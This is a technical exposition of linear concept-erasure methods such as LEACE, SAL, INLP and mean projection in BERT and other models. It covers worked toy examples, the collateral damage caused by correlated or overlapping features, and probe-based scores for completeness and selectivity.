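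SAL took 0.35 seconds to fit an eraser to BERT vectors of the biographies, while INLP took 35 minutes. Removing two directions with SAL lowered profession-classification accuracy from 80% to 78%, while INLP lowered it to 69%. SAL also needed fewer labels. Shao and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets but gave the erasers labels for the writer's dialect group on only 5,000. SAL kept sentiment accuracy within one percentage point of its original level, between 72% and 76%, while INLP reduced it to between 57% and 59%.

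Most of these comparisons retrained the final classifier after the edit. When Shao and colleagues kept the original classifier, its accuracy at predicting professions fell as they applied the projection more fully. An amnesic test also keeps the rest of the network unchanged, so its result depends on where the eraser moves the hidden states as well as which information it keeps.

### LEACE

LEACE chooses, among all affine erasers that satisfy PC = 0, the one that moves the hidden states least on average. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states and let W = Σ^(−1/2). If Σ has no inverse, W uses the pseudoinverse, which ignores directions in which the data do not vary. The eraser is

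h′ = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

where W⁺ undoes the multiplication by W, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WC. The computation has four steps.

1. Subtract the mean μ and multiply by W. This *whitening* gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes all covariance between coordinates.
2. Apply Q to pick out the part of the whitened state that covaries with the concept.
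3. Unwhiten this part by multiplying it by W⁺.
4. Subtract the result from the original hidden state.

For a two-valued concept, the formula reduces to a form that makes it easy to compare with the other erasers. Let c be the covariance between h and Z, and let β = Σ⁻¹c be the weights of the least-squares probe. Then

h′ = h − (β·(h − μ) / β·c) c

An eraser of this kind uses one set of weights to measure how strongly the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along some direction.

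| Eraser | Weights used to measure the concept | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, first step with a least-squares probe | β | β |
| Mean projection | c | c |
| LEACE | β | c |

INLP subtracts along the wrong direction, so some covariance with Z remains. Mean projection subtracts along the right direction, but the amount it subtracts includes anything else that varies along c. LEACE sets the amount using the best linear estimate of the concept and subtracts along the direction that makes the class means equal.

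### LEACE on the four points

*LEACE* includes the four points on which INLP needed two steps. As before, x₂ = x₁ + Z and c = (0, 1). The covariance matrix is Σ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. The inverse of Σ is [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], so β = (−1, 1) and β·c = 1. LEACE therefore subtracts x₂ − x₁ from the second coordinate, which gives the matrix

P = [[1, 0], [1, 0]]

The table follows each point through the steps. It shows the whitened coordinates multiplied by √5 to keep them whole.

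| Hidden state | Z | Whitened | Concept removed | Unwhitened (LEACE) | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−3, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, −3) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Whitening moves the points to the corners of a square, and an orthogonal projection then removes the concept. After either final edit, both classes occupy the same two positions, so no information about Z remains.

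The orthogonal projection sets x₂ to 0, while LEACE replaces it with x₁, the best linear guess at x₂ that does not involve Z. LEACE moves every point by a squared distance of 1. The orthogonal projection moves two points by a squared distance of 4 and leaves the other two in place, for an average of 2.

### Why the smallest edit is slanted

An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest place in its target space, but choosing a different target space can make the average movement smaller. Guardedness allows this choice because it requires only that P send the columns of C to zero, not that the edited states be orthogonal to those columns. LEACE uses an *oblique* projection, which moves points along the columns of C onto a space chosen to keep the average movement small. On the four points, this space is the line x₂ = x₁. Other erasers choose the space differently. He and colleagues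 describe SPLINCE, for example, as keeping the covariance with a task label.

The proof in *LEACE* treats each coordinate of the edited state as a separate problem. A coordinate of h is a weighted sum of whitened coordinates, which can be rotated so that only some of them covary with Z. The edited coordinate must give those zero weight. The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so changing the weight on one cannot compensate for removing another, and the smallest change keeps all the other weights as they were.

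Each coordinate has its own best solution, so the same eraser minimises the mean squared edit however the experimenter weights the coordinates, and more generally for every inner product used to measure length. It is the minimum only among affine edits, and only on average over the data used to fit it. A small edit can still have a large effect on the network, because later layers may be very sensitive to a direction in which the hidden states barely move.

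Full-rank SAL and LEACE have the same null space, so a linear map can convert either one's output into the other's. A linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights would therefore do equally well after either edit. LEACE has an advantage when the edited hidden states go to a component that is not retrained, such as the later layers of BERT, because it keeps those states closer to the ones the component was trained on.

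An experimenter who knows the label of every input can make a smaller edit still. EleutherAI derived an oracle version that subtracts the true label's contribution instead of a probe's estimate. For two classes, with Z coded as 0 or 1 and δ as the difference between the class means, it is

h′ = h − (Z − E[Z]) δ

On the four points, this gives the same result as LEACE because the probe there predicts Z perfectly. If the probe explains half the variance in Z, LEACE's mean squared edit is twice the oracle's. Because the oracle edit uses the label, it can add nonlinear information about the concept. In preliminary experiments at EleutherAI, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The researchers suspect that the method is most useful with a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the added information.

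### Gender in biographies

*LEACE* repeats an experiment that Ravfogel and colleagues used for RLACE, removing gender from BERT representations of biographies and then predicting professions. LEACE reduced linear gender classification to chance by removing one direction. RLACE came close to chance but took around 100 times as long.

The test also measured bias with the true-positive-rate gap. For each profession, this is the difference between the shares of its women and men whom the classifier labels correctly. The summary figure is the root mean square of these gaps over all professions.

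| | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The correlation between a profession's gap and its proportion of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier recovered some accuracy but restored most of the gap. This is compatible with the theorem, because guardedness makes the average output of any linear predictor the same for women and men over the whole dataset, whereas the gap compares women and men within one profession. A refitted classifier can still use differences that remain within professions.

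### Fitting the eraser on a finite sample

The theorem holds for whichever distribution supplies the means and covariances. In practice these are estimated from a sample, so guardedness is exact on that sample and only approximate on new hidden states. He and colleagues note that a logistic probe trained to its optimum on the fitting data must output a constant and score an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A validation probe needs separate data, because this score only confirms that the software solved the equations.

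A rough calculation shows how much data the estimate requires. If the whitened hidden states have d coordinates and n examples are split evenly between two classes, sampling error adds about 4d/n to the estimated squared distance between the class means. The true squared distance is at most 4. BERT's hidden states have 768 coordinates, so with 1,000 examples the error adds about 3, and much of the estimated direction may be noise. With 10,000 examples, it adds about 0.3.

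LEACE also has to estimate Σ, which has 295,296 distinct entries for 768 coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, the least-squares probe can usually fit the sample's labels perfectly, including their noise. A common remedy is *shrinkage*, which blends the estimate of Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), which trains a network to transmit data without revealing a private attribute, uses a shrinkage coefficient of 0.005.

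Shrinkage does not affect guardedness on the fitting data. In the two-class formula, replacing Σ⁻¹ with any other positive-definite matrix still maps c to zero, though the edit is no longer the smallest possible. At full shrinkage, Σ becomes a multiple of the identity and LEACE becomes mean projection, so partial shrinkage gives an eraser between the two. An experimenter can choose the amount of shrinkage by fitting the eraser at several settings and scoring each on separate data.

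An eraser also applies only to the network that produced the data it was fitted on. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* warns that if the network continues to train, it can move the private information into directions that a fixed eraser does not cover. Its training procedure therefore refits the eraser every five epochs (passes through the training data). A researcher who fine-tunes BERT after fitting an eraser would also need to fit a new one.

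### Numeric concepts

The LEACE formula also applies when the concept is a number, such as the length of a sentence, or a list of numbers. C then holds the covariance between the hidden state and each number. The guarantee is narrower, covering only linear predictors of those numbers scored by squared error. A linear predictor may still recover the square of a number, or whether it exceeds some threshold.

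Each additional number can add another column to C and another direction to remove. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme example where the concept to erase is an entire embedding (another model's vector for the same input). The cross-covariance matrix in its example is square and invertible, so P = 0 is the only solution and LEACE deletes the whole representation. Some of the covariances are small, but exact guardedness requires all of them to become zero.

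The directions LEACE would remove can also help locate a concept. In *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) fitted LEACE to labels for timing within words in the speech model HuBERT. In the two main directions, the hidden states trace roughly one circle per word. Marking a word boundary at the end of each circle gave an F-score of 64.3%, which combines the share of boundaries found with the share of marks that were correct. LEACE's directions worked better than directions taken from average hidden states without whitening. Naowarat and colleagues suggest that whitening reduces the influence of coordinates that simply have a large variance.

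### Norm growth

An oblique projection can make a centred hidden state longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. On the four points, LEACE moves (1, 0) to (1, 1), increasing its length from 1 to √2. *LEACE* reports that in early experiments that applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the hidden states in some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number, which never happened with SAL.

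The remedy mixes the two erasers. Let P be LEACE's matrix and R the matrix of full-rank SAL.

1. Compute the total variance of the hidden states before and after applying P.
2. If P increases it, form P′ = αP + (1 − α)R.
3. Solve a quadratic equation for the α that returns the total variance to its original value.

Both P and R send the columns of C to zero, so their mixture P′ does too and still guarantees guardedness. The mean squared edit of P′ is no larger than SAL's.

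With an exact covariance matrix, the total variance on the fitting data cannot grow. Each edited coordinate is uncorrelated with the part that LEACE removed, so the variance before the edit is the variance of the edited coordinate plus that of the removed part. On the four points, the total variance is 3, of which LEACE removes 1 and leaves 2. An increase on the fitting data therefore indicates shrinkage, rounding or another inaccuracy in the whitening. Hidden states unlike those in the fitting data can grow even when the variance on the fitting data does not, so it is worth comparing their lengths before and after the edit when running the later layers.

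### Steering and switching

*Steering* changes a model's output by adding a vector to its hidden states or removing one. The usual steering vector is the difference between the mean hidden states with and without a concept. To suppress the concept, practitioners often project that vector out. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this edit is identical to LEACE when the hidden states have zero mean and are whitened. Real hidden states rarely meet these conditions. When they don't, the edit is mean projection, which still guards the concept but moves the hidden states further than necessary.

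Gaintseva and colleagues also derived an edit that switches a two-valued concept to its opposite value. It subtracts twice as much as LEACE, so that the covariance with Z keeps its size and changes sign. For two classes this is

h′ = h − 2 (β·(h − μ) / β·c) c

On the four points, the second coordinate changes from x₁ + Z to x₁ − Z. The point (1, 2) moves to (1, 0), and (1, 0) moves to (1, 2), so each point lands exactly on one from the other class. Real data will seldom match this closely, because the probe estimates Z imperfectly. The formula also requires every input to have one of the two values. Gaintseva and colleagues developed MidSteer itself for cases where the two concepts cover only part of the data, or where one concept should be turned into another but not the reverse.

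## Why erasing one concept also removes others

An eraser fitted to one concept's labels removes whatever differs on average between the concept's values. Other concepts can contribute to that difference because they are correlated with the target concept in the data used to fit the eraser, or because the network stores them along directions that overlap with the target's.

One formula covers both. Suppose the network stores a concept W along a direction u and a concept Z along a direction v, so that

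h = W u + Z v + noise

where W and Z are each 0 or 1 and the noise is independent of both. The difference between the mean hidden states for Z = 1 and Z = 0 is then

δ = v + a u, with a = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0)

Suppose a representation encodes a binary concept Z along direction v and another concept W along direction u. The mean representations of the two Z classes then differ by δ = v + au, where a is the difference in W's mean between the classes. Linear guardedness requires an eraser to send δ, rather than v, to zero. If W and Z are correlated, a is not zero, so δ has a component along u even when u and v are at right angles. If they are uncorrelated, δ equals v, but removing v by orthogonal projection still shortens u unless the two directions are at right angles.

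### Correlated concepts on separate axes

Let W be the grammatical number of a sentence's subject and Z the number of the noun just before the verb, with 0 for singular and 1 for plural. Suppose each is plural half the time and they agree in 80% of sentences, so P(W = 1 | Z = 1) = 0.8 and P(W = 1 | Z = 0) = 0.2. The network stores W on axis x₁ and Z on a separate axis x₂, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25. Its later layers produce a plural verb whenever x₁ is greater than 0.5. This fixed readout is right in about 98% of sentences without using Z.

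The mean hidden state is (0.8, 1) when Z = 1 and (0.2, 0) when Z = 0, so an eraser for Z has to remove the direction of their difference, (0.6, 1). In two dimensions this leaves only one direction, (1, −0.6), and the coordinate along it is W − 0.6Z plus noise. The table gives this coordinate's average in each kind of sentence, after subtracting the overall mean of 0.2.

| Subject (W) | Nearest noun (Z) | Share of sentences | What remains |
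|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Plural | 40% | 0.2 |
| Plural | Singular | 10% | 0.8 |
| Singular | Plural | 10% | −0.8 |
| Singular | Singular | 40% | −0.2 |

The noise in this coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.29. When the two nouns agree, the coordinate's average is only 0.2 from the cut-off, so the readout gets 75% of these sentences right. It gets almost all the others right, for an overall accuracy of about 80%. Centred mean projection and LEACE give exactly the same result, because they multiply the remaining coordinate by 0.74 and 0.91 respectively, which moves no sentence across the cut-off. Retraining the readout would not help, because the edited state contains only this coordinate. Mean projection without centring would also shift the states relative to the cut-off and reduce accuracy to about 65%.

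As in the earlier example of *keys*, an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network relies on the nearest noun, so the experiment needs controls that can detect this kind of damage.

The damage follows from the requirement of guardedness. Deleting x₂ alone would not change the verb choice, but a probe could still use the subject's number to predict Z with 79% accuracy. To prevent this, the eraser leaves −0.6Z in the state, which cancels the average difference of 0.6 that W produces between the two values of Z.

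The cancellation holds only when all sentences are pooled. Among sentences with a plural subject, the remaining coordinate averages 0.2 if the nearest noun is plural and 0.8 if it is singular. A cut-off halfway between these averages correctly classifies about 85% of each group. *Conditional leakage* is information about one label that can still be read among inputs that share a value of another label. In this example, an edit that also removed Z within each value of W would have to delete both axes, which would remove W too.

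Both problems get worse as the correlation increases. The last column shows how accurately a halfway cut-off predicts Z among sentences with the same W, averaged over the two values of Z.

| Sentences where W = Z | Direction removed | Fixed readout of W | Z among sentences with equal W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0, 1) | 98% | 50% |
| 60% | (0.2, 1) | 96% | 65% |
| 70% | (0.4, 1) | 91% | 77% |
| 80% | (0.6, 1) | 80% | 85% |
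| 90% | (0.8, 1) | 66% | 89% |

INLP does worse on the same data. Without noise, its first least-squares probe would use only x₂, so the first projection would be the ideal edit. But a second probe would then predict Z from x₁ with 80% accuracy, so INLP would delete x₁ as well and reduce the readout to chance accuracy. With noise, the first probe also puts a little weight on x₁, but the second projection still leaves nothing.

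Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give a more extreme example: a hypothetical language model that uses the verb *walk* only in the plural and *go* only in the singular. Deleting the axis for number would leave the identity of the verb, from which the number could still be fully recovered. Only deleting the whole hidden state would remove all the information about number. They conclude that when other features are correlated with a concept, erasure should not be defined as successful only if no information about the concept remains.

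As an alternative to the ordinary measure, Guerner and colleagues split each hidden state into the part the eraser removes and the part it keeps, then combine parts from independently chosen contexts. This breaks the correlation between the parts, and by the resulting measure, deleting only the number axis is optimal. They used this measure to assess LEACE on verb number in the language model GPT-2 Large. LEACE removed 69% of the number information by the ordinary measure and 78% by theirs. It preserved essentially all the other information about the next word.

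The edit worked less well for sentiment about particular aspects of a restaurant, such as its food or noise level, and in one case it preserved only 60% of the other information. This may be partly because opinions about different aspects probably correlate in reviews. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the concept information that LEACE left behind came from correlated features or from a nonlinear encoding.

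### Why a probe uses features it does not need

In the W and Z example, the clues are noisy, so a probe is more accurate when it also uses W. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on another concept's features even when they don't improve its accuracy.

They assumed conditions that favour the probe. The hidden state consists of two separate groups of coordinates, one for the concept and one for the network's main task. A linear classifier can predict the concept's label perfectly from the concept's coordinates alone. The probe maximises its *margin*, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest points, as a linear SVM does. A logistic probe trained for long enough on separable data approaches the same solution under mild conditions.

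Four points show what can go wrong. Each has a task coordinate m and a concept coordinate p.

| (m, p) | Z | m + p | After removing (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 2 | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | +1 | 2 | (−2, 2) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 | (0, 0) |
| (1, −3) | −1 | −2 | (2, −2) |

The sign of p always gives the label, so a probe can predict it without m. A boundary based on p alone has a margin of 1, its distance from (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A slanted boundary based on m + p has a larger margin, because all four points are √2, or about 1.41, away from it. The SVM therefore gives m and p equal weight.

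The general proof starts from the best probe that uses only the concept's coordinates and rotates its weights slightly towards the task coordinates. Only the points nearest the boundary can limit the margin. If their task coordinates also separate the two values of Z, the rotation moves the boundary away from all of them. Every other point is farther away, so a small enough rotation increases the margin. Kumar and colleagues also prove that this separation is necessary when the concept has only one coordinate. A few points can therefore make the probe use the task feature, even if that feature is unrelated to the concept in the data as a whole.

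Their second theorem covers the consequences for INLP. On the four points, removing the probe's direction replaces the task coordinate m with (m − p)/2. A frozen task classifier that used only m now depends on the concept. It classifies a hidden state at (1, 3) correctly before the edit, but the edit moves that state to (−1, 1) and reverses the classifier's output. Later projections cannot undo the mixing, because a projection discards information. If the probe used only task coordinates, the first step would damage the task information and leave the concept intact, though Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely.

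The theorem also shows that each new direction INLP removes shortens the hidden states, so enough steps can reduce them to zero. In the experiments with real text, the states got shorter but did not vanish. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the states contained features unrelated to the concept, which INLP therefore left in place.

### INLP on classifiers that ignore the concept

To test these predictions, Kumar and colleagues needed networks for which an amnesic test should show no effect. They trained each task classifier only on examples with a single value of the concept, so the concept could not help it predict the labels. They then froze the classifier, ran INLP to remove the concept and measured task accuracy after each step. They used three real datasets and one artificial one.

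| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as *never* |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, estimated partly from dialect |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a sentence contain number words? | Sentence length |

The tests on real datasets used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and Kumar and colleagues repeated them with BERT itself. They varied how often the task and concept labels agreed in the data that INLP used, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. In the W and Z example, the agreement is 80%.

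On MultiNLI, INLP reduced the task classifier to chance accuracy at every level of agreement above 50%. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. In the artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. In each case, someone using an amnesic test would have concluded that the classifier relied on a concept it had never learned to use.

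Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the artificial task, Kumar and colleagues measured how the predicted probability changed when they lengthened or shortened a sentence. With 80% agreement, task accuracy began to fall six or seven steps into INLP. By then, changing the length shifted the probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began. INLP had made the classifier more sensitive to the concept it was supposed to remove, as the mixing theorem predicts.

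Stopping INLP when the probe reaches chance would not prevent the damage, because the probe stays above chance as long as it can predict the concept from correlated task features. Probes trained on a network without the concept's features were about 50% accurate when the labels were uncorrelated, and their accuracy rose with the correlation. Retraining the task classifier after each INLP step reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% on the three datasets tested when agreement between the labels exceeded 80%.

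These experiments are a severe test of INLP. The researchers ran about 20 steps, and on the real datasets they trained each probe for only one pass through the data, so some of the directions may be poor estimates. The comparison across levels of correlation is still informative because the number of steps and the training were the same at every level. On MultiNLI, the classifier lost its accuracy only when the correlation was present.

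### Training the network against a probe

Kumar and colleagues also studied *adversarial removal*, which retrains the network instead of editing its hidden states. A probe learns to predict the concept while the network learns to do its task and make the probe fail. RLACE also trains against a probe, but adjusts only a projection.

Their third theorem shows why adversarial training can fail to remove the concept. When a network's final representation has lost the concept, a small amount of the concept's features can be mixed back in. If this does not change the sign of the representation for any input, the adversarial probe's accuracy stays the same, but the task classifier's margin can increase because the concept is correlated with the task. Under further assumptions about the strength of that correlation, the combined training objective favours the network that still uses the concept.

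To measure this on real text, Kumar and colleagues looked at the examples that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. Their *spuriousness score* compares a classifier's accuracy on these examples with the accuracy of one that never learned the concept:

ψ = |1 − accuracy of the classifier / accuracy of the comparison classifier|

A score of 0 means the two do equally well. Adversarial removal lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above 0, and made no significant difference on the Twitter datasets. When the starting classifier did not use negation, adversarial training raised the score.

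The adversarial probe could not reveal the failure. On MultiNLI, its accuracy settled near the rate at which the two labels agreed, rather than at 50%. A probe could reach that accuracy using only the task features, so the result does not show whether the concept's own features are still present.

### Which of these failures closed-form erasers avoid

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every probe-based removal method will fail in similar ways. They did not test mean projection, SAL or LEACE, but their assumptions show which parts of their argument apply to those erasers.

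The argument about margins does not apply to mean projection or LEACE, because they use class averages instead of the points nearest a boundary. In the four-point example, the class means are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so they differ only along p. Mean projection sets p to 0 and leaves m unchanged. LEACE's least-squares probe has weights (0.5, 0.5), the same slanted direction as the SVM's, but LEACE changes only p. INLP would mix the two coordinates in its first step and delete everything in its second.

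Closed-form erasers make a single edit of limited rank, so they also avoid the gradual loss of the whole representation. They cannot remove the task features without also removing the concept, because δ always contains v as long as u and v point in different directions.

If a real correlation makes the task features differ on average between the concept's values, the condition PC = 0 forces the eraser to change those features. The remaining coordinate, W − 0.6Z, is the kind of mixture Kumar and colleagues describe, and it makes a readout of W sensitive to Z. A better probe or more data would not prevent this, because the true class means differ along W as well as Z.

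*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) gives the same explanation for why projections harm a main task. Experimenters can try to protect the task explicitly, but *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that earlier attempts lost linear guardedness.

### Overlapping directions inside the network

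The second cause of collateral damage is overlap between feature directions, which can occur even without any correlation in the data. A network can represent more features than its hidden state has coordinates, an arrangement called *superposition*. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so some must overlap.

Two features can share neurons without having overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. An eraser works with directions instead of individual neurons, so it can remove one of these features without changing the other.

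In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) calculated the distortion caused by separating features whose directions overlap. Let u and v be two feature directions of length 1, and let r be their cosine, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 or −1 when they lie on the same line. An orthogonal projection that sends v to zero shortens u to length √(1 − r²). An oblique projection can send v to zero and leave u unchanged, but it has to stretch some other vector.

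To see why, write u as a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

u = r v + √(1 − r²) s

where s has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. If Pv = 0 and Pu = u, then applying P to both sides gives

Ps = u / √(1 − r²)

The edit therefore stretches s, and any noise or other features in that direction, by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). No linear edit that meets both requirements has a smaller maximum stretch.

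| Cosine (positive or negative) | Length of u after flattening v | Smallest stretch that preserves u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |

When the cosine between u and v is 1 or −1, u is a multiple of v, so a linear edit that sends v to zero also sends u to zero.

Samanta and colleagues extended the bound to edits that only partly meet the requirements. If an edit never stretches any vector and removes v completely, the error in u is at least 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the cosine between u and v. When r is 0.9, the edited u is at least 0.56 away from the original.

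When the directions for concepts Z and W overlap but do not coincide, LEACE can use an oblique projection to erase Z while preserving W. If W and Z are uncorrelated and the hidden state contains nothing else, the least-squares probe for Z predicts it perfectly and gives no weight to W, so LEACE removes Z and preserves W exactly. Noise and other features make that probe less accurate, so LEACE also removes some of W.

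### Thirty autoencoders with opposite features

Samanta and colleagues tested the impossible case in small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each had 16 inputs and a hidden state of four coordinates. Every input was zero 90% of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0.2 and 1. They fixed the encoder so that two features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions. The inputs were independent, so correlation in the data could not cause any damage.

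They edited 30 such models to suppress B, then measured how well the output for B still detected B and the mean squared error in reconstructing A.

| Edit | AUROC for detecting B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Flatten B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE for B | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Retrain the output layer to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

LEACE reduced detection of B to chance and more than doubled the error on A. After LEACE, the autoencoders reconstructed A about as badly as a model that ignored the input and always output 0, which would have an error of about 0.041 on these inputs. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which does not cover preserving A.

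Retraining the output layer suppressed B without affecting A, because the output layer is nonlinear. It replaces negative values with zero, so it can respond to one end of an axis and not the other. The hidden state did not change and still contained the information about B. A linear edit of the hidden state cannot treat the two ends of the axis differently.

### What the toy model implies for language models

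The bound follows from geometry and holds for a hidden state of any size. The doubled error depends on an arrangement that Samanta and colleagues imposed, in a network with four times as many features as coordinates. Two random directions in BERT's 768 coordinates have a typical cosine of about 0.04, which requires a stretch of less than 0.1%. If BERT placed unrelated concepts at random, removing one would hardly affect any other single concept. The risk is greater for concepts that the network stores in similar or opposite directions.

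Correlation between concepts in the training data can lead a network to represent them in directions that are not at right angles, so these two causes of unintended erasure are likely to occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks keep correlated features at right angles when there is room, and otherwise place them close together. The networks tend to give opposite directions to features that rarely occur together. Samanta and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they let autoencoders learn their own encoders. Two features ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs when they were independent, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Preventing them from occurring together also made each feature rarer, so the change in correlation may not explain the whole increase.

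Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. The directions for the months formed a circle, and the direction for *Christmas* lined up with the one for *December*. This overlap helps the autoencoder, because the presence of *December* is evidence for *Christmas*. Erasing *December* would damage *Christmas* both because the words are correlated in the data and because their directions overlap. Related words also formed clusters, especially when the hidden state was small or training penalised large weights. Prieto and colleagues note that features in real language models cluster similarly.

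Neither study measures how much an eraser damages related concepts in a full-sized language model, and Samanta and colleagues leave that question open. An experimenter can partly separate the two causes by refitting the eraser on a sample in which the concepts are independent. In the W and Z example, refitting changes the removed direction from (0.6, 1) to (0, 1), and the readout stays at 98%. Damage that persists after rebalancing points to overlapping directions, errors in estimating the eraser, or a third concept that is still correlated with Z. The rebalanced eraser no longer prevents a probe from predicting Z in ordinary text, because the probe can still use W.

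## Measuring completeness and selectivity

If the experimenter doesn't score an edit separately, the network's answers have to serve as both the result and the evidence that the edit worked. Canby and colleagues built a framework that scores an edit's completeness and selectivity from 0 to 1 by comparing what probes predict from a hidden state before and after the edit.

### Validation probes

The framework relies on *validation probes*, classifiers that are not used to make the edit. One predicts the target concept, and the others predict concepts that the edit should not affect. The experimenter trains the probes on unedited hidden states, freezes them, and applies them to edited ones.

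The training data for validation probes must not overlap with the data used to fit the eraser. INLP removes the directions its own probes used, including their sampling errors. A validation probe trained on the same sentences would share those errors and overstate how much of the concept INLP had removed.

The concepts also have to be independent of each other in the validation probes' training data. Otherwise, a probe for the subject's number may partly rely on the neighbouring noun's number, and a perfect erasure would look incomplete. If a probe for the noun's number relied on the subject's, a perfectly selective edit would seem to have damaged information about the noun.

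Experimenters can usually make two properties independent by discarding sentences. In the Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues used for testing, the neighbouring noun is plural in about 14% of sentences with a singular subject and 29% of those with a plural subject. About 50,000 test sentences have a neighbouring noun, and the rarest of the four combinations of subject and noun number has about 4,000. Keeping equal numbers of each combination would leave about 16,000 sentences, roughly a third.

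The experimenter also has to decide how flexible the probes should be. A linear probe can find only linearly encoded concepts, while a flexible one may learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the hidden states. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme example of a captioning system in which a language model learns to describe images from a frozen image encoder's output. The language model is technically a probe of the encoder, but it learned much of the captioning task itself.

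This objection matters less when the same frozen probe is applied to a hidden state before and after an edit, because only the change counts. Canby and colleagues therefore used small neural networks with one to three hidden layers as their main validation probes. With linear probes, INLP and RLACE scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity, but the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. A flexible probe can also detect nonlinear traces of a concept, which linear erasure is not designed to remove.

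### From predictions to scores

All the scores use the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

d(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

For an eraser, the framework compares the target probe's prediction P̂ with the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the concept's k values a probability of 1/k. The largest possible distance from U is 1 − 1/k, so

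completeness = 1 − d(P̂, U) / (1 − 1/k)

A *counterfactual intervention* changes the concept to another value instead of removing it. Its target distribution puts all the probability on the new value, so its completeness is the probability that the probe gives to that value.

For selectivity, let P be a probe's prediction for some other concept before the edit and P̂ its prediction afterwards. The prediction moves furthest if all the probability shifts to the value that was least likely before, which is a distance of 1 − min P. Hence

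selectivity = 1 − d(P̂, P) / (1 − min P)

With several other concepts, the framework averages their selectivities. It then averages completeness and selectivity separately over all test inputs and combines the two averages into *reliability*, their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose that after erasing the subject's number, the target probe gives singular a probability of 0.8 and plural 0.2. The distance from the uniform distribution is 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Suppose also that the probability of the correct value for the neighbouring noun falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The distance is 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is about 0.78. Reliability is then about 0.53.

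Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. It stays close to the lower of the two, so an eraser that does nothing scores poorly despite its perfect selectivity. However, the score does not show which of the two is low. An edit with a completeness of 0.4 and a selectivity of 0.78 has the same reliability as one with the values swapped, although low completeness and low selectivity undermine different conclusions.

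### The agreement experiment

Canby and colleagues applied the framework to BERT's choice between verb forms such as *locks* and *lock*. They started with a collection of more than a million sentences and kept those for which both forms of the verb were in BERT's vocabulary. They used 40% of the sentences to train the validation probes, 40% to fit the edits and 20%, about 305,000, for testing. The target concept was the subject's grammatical number. The only other concept was the number of the neighbouring noun, and 83% of the test sentences have no such noun.

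They edited the last hidden state at the blank, immediately before BERT's prediction component. If they had edited an earlier layer, BERT could have recovered the subject's number from the hidden states of other words, because later layers combine information from all the tokens. Editing the last layer prevents this. It also makes the setting unusually simple, since almost none of the network is left to process the edited state.

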